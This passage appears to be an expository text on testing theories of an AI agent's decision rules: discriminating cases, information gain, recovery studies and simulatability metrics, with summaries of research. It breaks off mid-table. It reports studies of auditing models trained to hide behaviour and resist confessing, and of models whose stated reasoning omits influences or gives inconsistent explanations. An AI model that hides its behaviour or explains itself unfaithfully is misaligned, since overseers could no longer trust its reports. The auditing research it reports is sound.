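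A set of cases can produce very consistent responses and still fail to distinguish between rival models. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six models of how different two faces look to people. People judged one set of face pairs, which covered a wide range of dissimilarity, very reliably, but no model clearly won on it. On another set, chosen because the models made different predictions about it, a network trained to recover the settings of the program that drew each face matched human judgments significantly better than the other five.

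A theory can win on discriminating cases and still be inaccurate. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used eight-word sentences on which language models disagreed. In every such comparison, the noise ceiling was significantly above the models' accuracy, so people's judgments had structure that none of the models captured. For the refund agent, each discriminating case has only two possible outcomes, so either A or B must predict it correctly, even if the agent follows neither.

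Discriminating cases therefore need to include some where only A predicts a grant and some where only its rival does. Suppose all 60 cases describe a defect and have no photo. An agent that grants 80% of requests regardless of content would match A on about 48 of them and appear to follow it. If 30 of the cases instead have a photo and no defect, the same agent would match A on about 24 of the first kind and 6 of the second, so A and its rival would tie at about 30 matches each. Using both kinds of case can also reveal theories that nobody had considered, as the table shows.

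| Request | A: defect | B: photo | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect and photo | Grant | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Defect, no photo | Grant | Deny | Deny | Grant |
| Photo, no defect | Deny | Grant | Deny | Grant |
| Neither | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

An agent that requires both would match A on half of the discriminating cases and B on the other half. The totals would show a tie between A and B, but the two middle rows would show that the agent denied almost everything.

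The choice of rivals matters as much as the choice of cases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested English descriptions of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One network writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it. A true description led to a better reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it did better than fluent descriptions that differed from it in a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not clearly better than chance. Similarly, a rule set for the refund agent might easily outperform one written for a travel agent and still be indistinguishable from a version of itself with one wrong condition.

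### Choosing cases by expected information gain

With hundreds of candidate cases, the owner can rank them by expected information gain, which is how much the agent's response to a case should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Prystawski and colleagues use the formula

EIG(c) = H(M) − Σᵣ P(r | c) H(M | r, c),

where c is a candidate case, r is a possible response, and H(M) is the entropy of the probabilities assigned to the theories before the test. H(M | r, c) is the entropy that remains after response r. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

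Suppose A and B start out equally likely, so H(M) is 1 bit. For the candidate case, a cracked kettle with no photo, A predicts a grant and B predicts a denial, each with a probability of 0.8. A grant would raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8, and a denial would lower it to 0.2. Either response would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits. If A and B both predicted a grant with a probability of 0.8, neither response would change their probabilities, and the gain would be zero.

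Ambiguous cases fall in between. If the customer with the cracked kettle attaches a picture of the receipt, the probability of a grant is still 0.8 under A, but readers of B may split evenly over whether a receipt counts as a photo. The probability under B is then 0.5, and the gain is 0.07 bits. A and B disagree on 3% of the requests in the log, so a random request has an average gain of less than 0.01 bits, and it takes about 33 of them to provide as much information as one clear discriminating case.

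The formula assumes that one of the listed theories is correct, so it cannot favor cases that would reveal an unlisted one. It can also lead to repetitive tests. With the four theories in the table, requests with only a defect and requests with only a photo start with the same expected gain. A program that ranks every candidate once might fill the test with defect-only requests, which can never distinguish A from "either is enough". Recalculating after each small batch fixes this, because once those two theories are the most probable, nearly all the remaining expected gain comes from photo-only requests.

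A language model can propose candidate experiments, but a program should check them. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) found that the language models of the time were good at proposing and revising rules but did not consistently beat random choice at proposing experiments. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulation step. Its system studies how people choose between two products rated by experts of differing reliability. A language model proposes an experiment and a measure on which two theories should differ. A program then simulates both theories and accepts the proposal only if the results would differ clearly with 25 participants.

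In one check, the researchers simulated participants who stuck with one option regardless of the ratings. The system identified this strategy in all three runs with experiments it designed and in none of the three with random experiments. Its experiments' ability to separate the theories may not fully explain this difference. When the researchers told the language model to design experiments without favoring either theory, its designs separated the theories about as well, but the system missed the strategy in all three runs.

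Jagadish and colleagues' work with human participants also shows that two theories can remain tied after a successful follow-up. Both had an average squared error of 0.018. Under the diminishing-returns theory, an extra point counts for less when a rating is already high. Under the threshold theory, people sort ratings into good enough and not good enough. The researchers preferred the diminishing-returns theory because 20% of its predictions were close to 50–50, compared with 54% of the threshold theory's.

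The researchers then registered the diminishing-returns theory's predictions in advance and tested them on new participants. On trials designed to separate it from each of three older theories, people's choices matched it 26 to 36 percentage points more often than they matched the older theory. None of those trials compared it with the threshold theory. In another part of the test, people chose a one-point advantage between low ratings over an equal advantage between high ratings 58% of the time. Someone who treats any rating above zero as good enough would choose the same way, so the test still doesn't distinguish between the two new theories.

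### When behavior cannot decide

Sometimes the owner cannot obtain cases where the rival rule sets predict different things. If the shop's form requires a photo with every defect complaint and accepts photos only with such complaints, the agent will never receive one without the other, and the owner may have no copy of the agent to test outside the form. Other kinds of evidence may then help.

Psychologists can ask human participants to say what they are thinking as they decide. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reports change which cognitive models a language model discovers. The data came from 72 people who each made 19 risky choices while thinking aloud. For each person, the language model wrote candidate programs from the choices alone, and then from the choices and the transcript together.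 The researchers kept the best program from ten runs under each condition and sorted these programs into three main classes by structure. Programs in one class calculate an overall value for each option before comparing them, while those in another apply if-then rules.

Adding the verbal reports changed the class of the best program for 69.4% of participants. It also improved the fit for 59.7% of participants, measured on ten choices left out of the prompt, and the average improvement was statistically significant. Xie and colleagues conclude that the reports help identify mechanisms that choices alone cannot reveal.

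The improved fit is some evidence for this, but the researchers also used those ten choices to pick the winning programs, so they were not a final test. The 69.4% figure is harder to interpret because the researchers don't report how often the winner's class changes between two sets of runs that both use choices alone. If each winner's class were picked at random from three equally likely classes, it would differ between conditions for 67% of people even if the reports had no effect. The real process is probably less random, but only repeated runs without the transcripts could show how much of the change came from the reports.

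The closest equivalent for the refund agent is the reasoning it writes before a decision. If that reasoning keeps mentioning photos and never mentions defects, the owner has some reason to favor B. But a model can leave out what influenced its decision, so this is weaker evidence than a decision on a case where the rule sets predict different decisions.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look there for signs of which rule it follows. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used inputs unlike the training data to determine which of several rules each model followed. Structures visible inside a model on ordinary inputs helped predict which rule it would follow on the unusual ones. This worked even when disabling those structures didn't change the behavior, so a structure can be a useful sign of a rule without carrying it out.

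### Whether a tie needs a winner

Some researchers doubt that evidence has to single out one theory. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Philosophers still debate whether evidence can or should be a basis for choosing between such theories.

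*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping a set of equally good explanations and combining them. In one example, several accurate models learned a simple credit-score formula with four inputs, but a standard explanation method weighted the inputs differently for each model and sometimes ranked their importance in a different order.

For forecasting, keeping both theories can be safer than choosing one. Suppose the owner cannot tell whether A or B is right and averages their probabilities. On a case where they make opposite predictions, the average is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. The correct rule set would give an expected loss of 0.50 and the wrong one 1.33, so picking one at random would give an expected loss of 0.92. The owner can also have a person review any request on which the two disagree.

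The opposing view is that a tie leaves the question unanswered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts it as a failure when several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well, because they can diverge without limit on unseen data. In research on reading, *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects to comparing dozens of language models on how well their estimates of a word's unexpectedness predict human responses, then declaring the best predictor the best theory. Because many different models produce similar estimates, the paper asks researchers to commit to the kinds of model they consider plausible as accounts of human language processing, and to say which features of a model matter for their question.

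Li's own mathematics supports part of this concern. Li proves that an explanation that matches the true model on current data, but is systematically wrong in some region, will do worse than the true model if enough new cases come from that region. In the refund example, B is 60 percentage points less accurate than A on discriminating cases. Those cases currently make up 3% of requests, so the overall gap is 1.8 points. If the shop made photos optional and the share rose to 30%, the gap would be 18 points.

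The two formulations of mechanics agree on every possible observation, while A and B agree only on the requests customers happen to send. An owner who just wants to forecast next week's refunds can use either A or B, but one who plans to change the photo policy should first run the 60 cases where their predictions differ. If two rule sets would make the same prediction for every possible request, they differ only in wording, and the owner can keep whichever one readers apply more consistently.

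## Testing the method on behavior whose rule is known

Suppose the owner has run the 60 discriminating cases and rule set A has won. The owner cannot check this result against the agent's real rule, because nobody knows it. But they can run the same procedure on an agent whose rule they chose and see whether the procedure finds it. This is called a recovery study. Psychologists use one version to test estimates of a model's parameters and another to test the choice between models.

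### Parameter recovery

Wilson and Collins describe parameter recovery in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The researcher picks parameter values, simulates choices from a model with those values, fits the model to the simulated choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. Over many repetitions, the estimates should correlate closely with the true values and should not be consistently too high or too low. If they fail this test, the code has a bug or the experiment provides too little information.

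Recovery can work for some values and fail for others. One parameter in the slot-machine example sets how consistently a player picks the machine that seems better. Players with high and very high values behave almost identically, so fitting the model can't distinguish them. Estimates can also be poor because the model leaves something out. When Wilson and Collins simulated players who favored one side and fitted a model without that preference, they got poor estimates of how the players learned. Adding the preference made the estimates much better. The refund agent could have a similar bias toward leniency. If it wrongly grants far more requests than it wrongly denies, the owner should fit separate error rates for grants and denials.

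Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, ran this check on a cognitive model of language models. In their task, an agent presses any of four buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and sees red or green each time. It then must name the one button that gives red 90% of the time instead of 50%. The model's memory parameter describes whether the agent gives more weight to early or recent evidence, and a second parameter describes how strongly its final choice depends on that evidence. The researchers simulated games using each agent's fitted values and then refitted the model. They generally recovered the parameters, but the data constrained the memory parameter only weakly for agents that chose nearly at random. The model multiplies the remembered evidence by the second parameter before each final choice, so when that parameter is close to zero,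 every memory setting produces nearly random choices. Similarly, no procedure can recover a rule about photos from an agent that decides almost entirely by chance.

### Model recovery and the confusion matrix

Model recovery tests whether a comparison identifies the model that generated the data. The researcher simulates data from every candidate, fits every candidate to each data set, and counts how often each one fits best. The counts form a confusion matrix, with a row for each model that generated data and a column for each model that was fitted. If the comparison never makes a mistake, all the counts fall on the diagonal.

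Wilson and Collins simulated 100 data sets from each of five models of the slot-machine player and used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to select a model for each data set. In the simplest model, the player presses buttons at random. The most complex model combines learning from payouts with a habit of repeating earlier choices. The other three are win-stay-lose-shift, learning alone, and habit alone. The results for the simplest and most complex models seem to contradict each other.

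| Model | Share of its own data sets on which it wins | Probability that it generated the data, given that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random pressing | 100% | 54% |
| Learning plus habit | 30% | 97% |

The first column of figures comes from reading along a row of the confusion matrix, and the second from reading down a column. Wilson and Collins call the table of column results the inversion matrix and calculate it with Bayes' rule:

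P(X generated the data | Y wins) = P(Y wins | X) P(X) / Σ_Z P(Y wins | Z) P(Z),

where Z runs over all the candidates. If the candidates are equally likely at the start, this means dividing each entry by its column total. Learning plus habit won on 30 of its own data sets and, as the 97% implies, on only one of the other 400 (30/31 ≈ 0.97). Random pressing won on all 100 of its own and on about 85 of the others (100/185 ≈ 0.54). Noisy players can look random, and BIC favors models with few parameters, which probably explains most of those 85 wins. When the researchers simulated less noisy players, the models became much easier to identify.

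A researcher with real data knows which model won and wants to know which one produced the behavior, so they need the inversion matrix. The matrix depends on how plausible each model was beforehand. If the researcher had given learning plus habit only a 5% chance and split the rest evenly among the other four models, a win for that model would raise its chance to about 86%.

The same imbalance arises when one rule set is a longer version of another. Suppose the short rule is "grant when the customer reports a defect", and the long rule adds "except on sale items". The 500 test requests include 12 defective sale items, and the agent follows its real rule 80% of the time. The owner picks the long rule only if its lead is statistically significant, and otherwise prefers the shorter text. The long rule must then be right on at least 10 of the 12 items, which gives this confusion matrix:

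| Agent's real rule | Owner picks the short rule | Owner picks the long rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Long | 44% | 56% |

If the owner picks the long rule, it is almost certainly the real one. If the owner picks the short rule, it has only about a 69% chance (100/144) of being real, assuming both rules were equally likely at the start. With 40 defective sale items among the 500 requests, the owner would identify the long rule 98% of the time.

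Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with human data in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*. In the two-step task, a person's first choice usually leads to one particular pair of options, and the second choice may pay money. The researchers compared a full model, which had several mechanisms for updating beliefs about the payoffs, with three simpler versions that each lacked one of those mechanisms and a fifth model from a different theory. On simulated data, the procedure often misidentified the full model as one of two simpler versions, but it identified the fifth model correctly every time.

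BIC and AIC then gave conflicting results on the choices of 23 real participants. BIC favored those two simpler versions, which were estimated to fit 44% and 35% of participants best. AIC favored the full model, at 70%. The researchers went ahead with the full model because the recovery study had shown that simpler versions often win even on data the full model generated. That is a fair reason to doubt the BIC result, but the simpler versions would also win if they were correct, so the choice remains open. The researchers also reported results for the two simpler versions. On both criteria, the full model and its variants together beat the fifth model.

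Garrido-Pérez and colleagues also found that extra data can improve parameter recovery without improving model recovery. When they fitted the full model to choices alone, only one parameter had a correlation above .6 between its true and recovered values. Adding reaction times raised most of these correlations above .84 but did little to distinguish the full model from its simpler versions. Similarly, running each request to the refund agent 50 times would precisely estimate how often the agent grants it, but could not distinguish two rule sets that predict the same decisions.

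### Selection recovery and discovery recovery

A recovery study of verbal theories can be run at two levels of difficulty. In selection recovery, the true rule is among the candidates and the procedure has to pick it. This tests the reader, the cases and the score. In discovery recovery, the procedure is given only the agent's decisions and has to write the rule, which also tests whoever or whatever writes the rules.

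Running both tests helps locate a fault. If the procedure picks the true rule when it is on the list but never writes it, the problem lies with the rule writer or the cases it saw. If the procedure does not pick the true rule when it is on the list, a better rule writer will not fix the problem.

The owner should also test agents whose rule is not among the candidates, because a comparison produces a winner even when every candidate is wrong. Wilson and Collins describe a simulation in which a learner faced a task where the better option later became the worse one. The researchers fitted two models, both wrong. The model that only repeated earlier choices fitted better than the one that responded to payouts, although it could never reproduce the learner's switch to the new option. With a planted rule, the owner knows the noise ceiling exactly and can check whether the procedure gives a warning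 when even the winner falls far below it.

In a small discovery study, *Inverse Constitutional AI* tests its algorithm on three sets of 30 preferences, each set made from three known principles. The first set followed arbitrary tastes, preferring cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The second favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed the second. The algorithm then wrote constitutions from each set. On the arbitrary and reversed sets, a language model matched the preferences notably better with a constitution than without one. On the second set, the model already agreed with nearly all the preferences, so a constitution could improve the match only slightly.

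A planted rule that the reader would have guessed anyway is a poor test. The constitutions often closely resembled the true principles, which is encouraging, but the researchers measured agreement on the same preferences the algorithm had used to write them. A stricter test would use new preference pairs made from the same principles.

### Building a target with a known rule

The easiest way to make a test target with a known rule is to put the rule in a model's instructions. The owner can copy the refund agent and tell the copy to follow rule set A within minutes. But the copy may follow the rules loosely or mix them with its usual behavior.

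Fine-tuning takes more resources than prompting but leaves no written rule in the prompt. The type of training affects how hard the rule is to find. Among the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behavior. Stronger training against confessing also made models harder to audit. A method that succeeds with one type of training may fail with another, so a good recovery study includes several types.

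Program code can follow a rule exactly or make errors at a chosen rate, and it can produce thousands of decisions at almost no cost. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) uses code to build artificial worlds for testing systems that generate hypotheses. Each world keeps the variable names and typical values of a public data set but replaces the relationships between the variables. The worlds contain 351 planted mechanisms in total. Some are deliberately misleading, such as a trend that reverses when the data are split into groups.

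Code can also alter the output of a real model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) planted flaws in the predictions of models trained on real patient data, so the flaws were mixed with natural irregularities. Similarly, the shop owner could let the real agent decide each request and have a program reverse the decision whenever an order is over $200 and has no photo.

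The owner then has to check that the target follows the intended rule. Plunkett and colleagues estimated their fine-tuned models' weights from 50 new choices per character, and the estimates correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. They judged the self-reports against the estimated weights because those described what the models actually did. If a copy of the refund agent that should follow A keeps denying refunds on expensive items, its real rule includes price, and a rule writer who adds "unless the item is expensive" is correct.

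The rule writer must not learn the planted rule from a file name or an error message. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models*, the researchers built a tool that revealed nothing about the planted flaws, even when a request failed. They fixed the criteria for judging the results before the first run and read every request afterwards.

### Scoring a recovered rule

When the owner knows the true rule, they can compare its predictions with those of the recovered rule on every type of request, including combinations that customers rarely send. One measure is the root mean squared error:

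RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²],

where pᵢ is the probability of a grant under the true rule and p̂ᵢ is the probability under the recovered one. If both rules give probabilities of 0.8 or 0.2 and they disagree on a tenth of requests, the error is √(0.1 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.19.

The wording needs its own score. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) describes how DiscoveryBench, a test of data-driven discovery, scores wording. A language model breaks the true and proposed hypotheses into parts, compares their contexts, variables and asserted relationships, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. For rule set A, the context might be household goods, the variables might be a reported defect and the agent's decision, and the relationship might be that a reported defect leads to a grant.

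The prediction score and the wording score can differ widely. Changing "and" to "or" in "Grant if the customer reports a defect and attaches a photo" alters one word but reverses the predicted decision whenever only one condition holds. "The customer says the item is broken" and "the customer describes a fault" share few words but predict nearly the same decisions. The prediction score matters more to an owner who wants forecasts, while the wording score matters when the owner wants to know which feature of a request to change.

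A fixed answer key can also mark true statements as wrong, because a rule writer may notice a real consequence of the planted rule that the rule's designers didn't list. *Searching for What Matters* argues that open-ended discovery needs more than matching against fixed answers. Its researchers control how the data are generated, so they can check an unlisted causal claim by changing the variable it names.

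Extra findings can be false too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models*, a language model found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported failed a check against the prediction model. A score based only on planted flaws would not have counted these failures. The owner should count false findings and include some agents with no planted rule.

### Known rules in an automated laboratory

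AUTO-PSYCH, the system that Prystawski and colleagues built to study how people judge the randomness of coin flips, faced simulated participants with known rules before it faced people. The system runs on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeats the following steps:

1. Propose. An agent writes a theory in plain English, then translates it into a short program that gives a probability for each choice. Its instructions allow one mechanism per theory, because earlier versions of the system blended many heuristics into programs that stated no specific hypothesis.
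2. Design. Another agent suggests 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and a program selects the pairs with the highest expected information gain.
3. Fit. The system collects choices and fits every program to them.
4. Criticize. A critic agent simulates choices from the best program and looks for statistics on which they differ significantly from the real ones.
5. Revise. An agent sees these failures and writes new theories. After two rounds of criticism and revision, the best program goes forward to the next experiment.

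The system normally starts with four theories adapted from published research. For the recovery study, the researchers removed one, simulated participants who followed it, and let the system run three experiments on them. They did this five times for each theory and compared the winning program's choice probabilities with the removed theory's on every pair of sequences up to eight flips long. The winning programs consistently came closer to the removed theory than the best of the three remaining theories did.

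All four theories may have been in Gemini's training data, so it could still recall a theory that had been taken off the list. The researchers therefore also tested four "alien" rules that do not match human psychology. Under these rules, a sequence looked more random if it had more heads, fewer heads, longer runs, or a greater imbalance between heads and tails. The system recovered these rules too, with apparently smaller errors than for the published theories. Recalling the literature would not have been enough, because the system needed data to learn that these participants found long runs random. The researchers suggest that the alien rules may have been easier to discover because they were so simple.

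Recovery became much less reliable when the researchers removed the cycle of criticism and revision. The system sometimes still beat the starting theories, but less consistently.

In the three runs with real people, each experiment had 40 participants. Each run produced at least one program that fitted better than the four starting theories. To estimate the noise ceiling, the researchers measured how well one half of the responses predicted the other half, then adjusted for the smaller size of each half. The ceiling was 0.80, so a perfect theory could explain about 80% of the variation in average choices between pairs. The best program explained 66.4%, which is 83% of the ceiling.

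The researchers then refitted the best program from each run to data from the other two runs. The first run's program beat the best starting theory by 79 nats (standard error 15.5), and the second run's beat it by 68 (standard error 14.5). The third run's program led by only 21.6 (standard error 18.0), so its advantage could be due to chance.

The winners make similar predictions from different mechanisms, which also points to a weakness in the recovery test. The researchers scored recovery by predictions alone, so a program could score well even if it described a different mechanism from the one that generated the data.

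### Asking a model to state weights chosen at random

In the condo experiments, Plunkett and colleagues set a kind of discovery test in which the target model itself had to state the rule. Each of the 100 characters chose whichever option had the higher total

U = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that attributes are comparable, and wᵢ is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100.

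The researchers chose the weights at random, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. If they had trained him to want the large one, a model could have described his preferences correctly by common sense, without drawing on any information about its own behavior. Because the weights were random, guesses based on common sense have an expected correlation of zero with them. With five weights for each of 100 characters, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±.09, whereas the models' reports reached .54 and .50.

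Training did not fully replace the models' original preferences, so even with random weights, common sense might have helped the models guess the preferences that remained. The near-zero correlation for the untrained models rules this out. The researchers also collected choices and reports in separate conversations, so that no model could work out its weights by rereading its choices.

In the last experiment, the models chose for 100 characters who had not appeared in training, such as Jean Valjean shopping for cereal. The weights were not random, because the models relied on their own ideas of what each character would like. Their reports correlated with the weights behind these choices at .46 for GPT-4o and .40 for GPT-4o-mini. After the models were trained on accurate reports about the original characters, the correlations rose to .71 and .70. General knowledge could account for much of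 the starting correlation, because it can shape both a choice and a description of that choice. It is a weaker explanation for the rise, because the weights in the training reports were random. Part of the rise may have come from the models learning to use the reporting scale better.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the random-weight experiment with the Qwen3 family of open models. Before any training, all but the smallest model described their own choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions, which random weights are meant to prevent. After training, models of every size followed the random weights well, with correlations of about .9, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its weights accurately again. The reports of two mid-sized models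 correlated negatively with their behavior, and the researchers could not explain why.

A tuned version of the largest model learned to follow the weights long before it could state them:

| Training steps | Correlation of choices with planted weights | Correlation of self-reports with weights used in choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

The researchers never trained this model to report its weights. A check of its choices after 1,000 steps would have confirmed that it followed the rule, but its description of the rule was nearly useless. The owner therefore cannot assume that a target can state a rule because it follows one.

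Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of accurate reporting in 32 pairs of models. In the models that reported accurately, the components that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting (average similarity 0.34, against 0.08 in the inaccurate models). Some inaccurate models scored higher than some accurate ones, so the measure is better at distinguishing the two groups than at classifying individual models.

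Both studies used five weights that add up, which is much simpler than most rule sets. They also compared numbers with numbers rather than asking a separate reader to predict choices from a model's report. The refund owner could add that step and still use random rules. Given ten yes-or-no features of a request, a program could pick two at random, decide at random whether each must be present or absent, and join them with "and" or "or". That gives 45 × 4 × 2 = 360 possible rules, so someone who knows the format would have a 1 in 360 chance of guessing the right one. Many of these rules would be odd, such as granting refunds only to impolite customers with no photo, and a reader could not guess them from common sense.

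### Why recovery is a best case

Wilson and Collins call a successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the process behind real behavior is probably far more complex than any model the researcher considers. A failed recovery is therefore stronger evidence than a successful one. If the procedure cannot find a two-condition rule in an agent built to follow it, the owner has little reason to trust what the procedure finds in the real agent. A procedure that does find the rule may still fail on behavior that no short text describes.

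Planted rules are also likely to be easier to find than natural ones, because someone has to think of the rule and state it, which tends to make it short and clear. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models* examined both planted flaws and natural findings. The language model succeeded on 96% of the planted flaws, but the unexpected relationships it reported held up in later patients no more often than those found by a regression scan, a routine statistical search. Although the two success rates measure different things, the high score on planted flaws did not carry over to an advantage on natural findings.

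The owner can make the test more realistic by matching the planted rules to the real agent. Wilson and Collins advise simulating with parameter values like those fitted to real data. For a rule set, this means planting one with about as many conditions as the set the procedure found, conditions that apply about as often, and a similar error rate. The owner should then add conditions until recovery starts to fail.

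Suppose the procedure recovers the rule for 19 of 20 agents with two conditions but only 6 of 20 with four, and writes a two-condition rule for 12 of the other 14 four-condition agents. If it then writes a two-condition rule for the real agent, and both kinds of agent were equally likely at the start, the probability that the real agent uses only two conditions is 19/31, or about 61%. The owner can still use the rule to forecast refunds if it scores well on held-out requests, but should test more features before concluding that the agent ignores everything the rule leaves out.

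## How simulatability metrics measure up

Researchers already score explanations of AI models by simulatability, or how well they help a reader predict the model's behavior. Most of these explanations concern a single answer, and the reader has to apply them to other cases. The metrics are still close enough to a comparison of rule sets that the same tests apply to them.

### Gain, leakage and precision

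The simplest metric, simulatability gain, compares one reader's accuracy with and without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation.

The subtraction builds in the no-theory baseline.

In early studies, the reader predicted the same answer that the explanation was about. This creates label leakage. If the agent writes "I approved this refund because the kettle arrived cracked", a reader can repeat the decision without learning anything about the agent's other decisions. Grammar alone can also reveal the answer. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, studied models that judge whether one statement follows from another. Explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to accompany a yes, and "A is not a B" tends to accompany a finding of contradiction.

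In 2020, Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). The reader makes an extra prediction from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. If that prediction is right, the case counts as leaking. The researcher then calculates the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and gives the two equal weight:

LAS = ½ (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases).

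Suppose the explanation gives away the answer in 80 of 100 cases. The gain is 0.30 on those cases and zero on the other 20, so the ordinary gain is 0.24 and LAS is 0.15. LAS reduces the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it, and here it gives half of the weight to only 20 cases. Sia and colleagues also object to metrics that use a separate model as the reader, because the same explanation could get a different score if that model changed. Their objection applies to every metric in this section.

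A more thorough remedy is to ask the reader about different inputs, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues did in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Their procedure for measuring counterfactual simulatability has four steps:

1. Explain. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Alter. Language models write related questions that the explanation should bear on.
3. Predict. The reader decides which answer the explanation implies for each new question, and sets aside questions for which it implies none.
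4. Compare. The target model answers the new questions.

If C is the set of questions that remain after step 3, the two metrics are

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x) = o(x)]

generality = 1 − average of α(x, x′) over all pairs in C,

where h(x) is the reader's prediction for question x, o(x) is the target model's answer, and α is the similarity between two questions, for example how many words they share. Precision is the share of predictions that come true. Generality is high when an explanation supports predictions about questions that have little in common.

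In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it was not. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, even though different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38.

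Chen and colleagues also checked whether precision can detect bad explanations. They took questions that a model normally got right and forced it to justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the metric can detect an explanation that argues for the opposite answer. An explanation that is wrong in only one detail would be a harder test.

The main weakness of precision is that it has no baseline for how well readers would predict without a theory. The two models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly on average, so a reader who knew the right answers and ignored the explanations might have predicted the models' answers nearly as often as the actual readers did (79.8% average precision). This comparison is rough, because the new questions may have been easier or harder than the originals. On a second task, predicting which of two responses people preferred,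 GPT-4's explanations reached a precision of at least 91.5%, but GPT-4 was also the reader, so it may have been predicting its own choices. Precision also ignores questions for which the explanation implied no answer, about 41% of the new questions on the first task.

### Normalized gain across 18 models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a study that restored the baseline and divided the gain by the room for improvement. The result is Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

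NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The researchers tested 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of the seven datasets called for forecasts, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh posed moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In each of the 7,000 pairs of cases, the target model answered the first case and explained its answer. The second case differed from the first in at most two features. The researchers drew it from existing data because artificial edits can produce impossible combinations, such as a patient whose medical details contradict each other. Five language models served as readers. Each received both cases and the target model's answer to the first, then predicted its answer to the second, with and without the explanation.

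Explanations raised the readers' average accuracy for every target model. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5%, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, where it rose from 70.4% to 81.2%.

The researchers also gave readers an explanation written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The target models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The advantage is consistent but small. The other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it was not specific to the target model.

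Some of the gain seems to come from correcting readers' errors. When the target model gave the same answer to both cases, readers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for readers with one. Many sensible explanations of the first answer might reduce these errors, whether or not they described how the target model decides.

The size of the gain also depends on the reader. The three weaker readers gained 11 to 12 percentage points in accuracy, and the two stronger ones gained about 5. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without an explanation, and Gemma 3 27B was right 79.5% of the time with one, so switching from Gemma to Gemini improved accuracy about as much as giving Gemma an explanation.

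The explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the target model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to make the car swerve into the men.

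### Correcting NSG for the noise ceiling

NSG divides by the distance to 100% accuracy, which no reader can reach if the target model answers partly at random. Suppose that accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and the noise ceiling is also 0.80. NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33, which suggests that two thirds of the possible improvement is missing. In fact, nothing predictable is left. If b is accuracy without the explanation, a is accuracy with it and c is the noise ceiling, a better measure is

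corrected NSG = (a − b) / (c − b),

which equals 1 in this example.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates the effect of randomness for two of the 18 target models by having each answer the questions many times. It then calculates the NSG of an ideal reader that always predicts the model's most common answer. Dividing the measured NSG by this maximum gives the corrected value.

| Target model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG | Corrected NSG |
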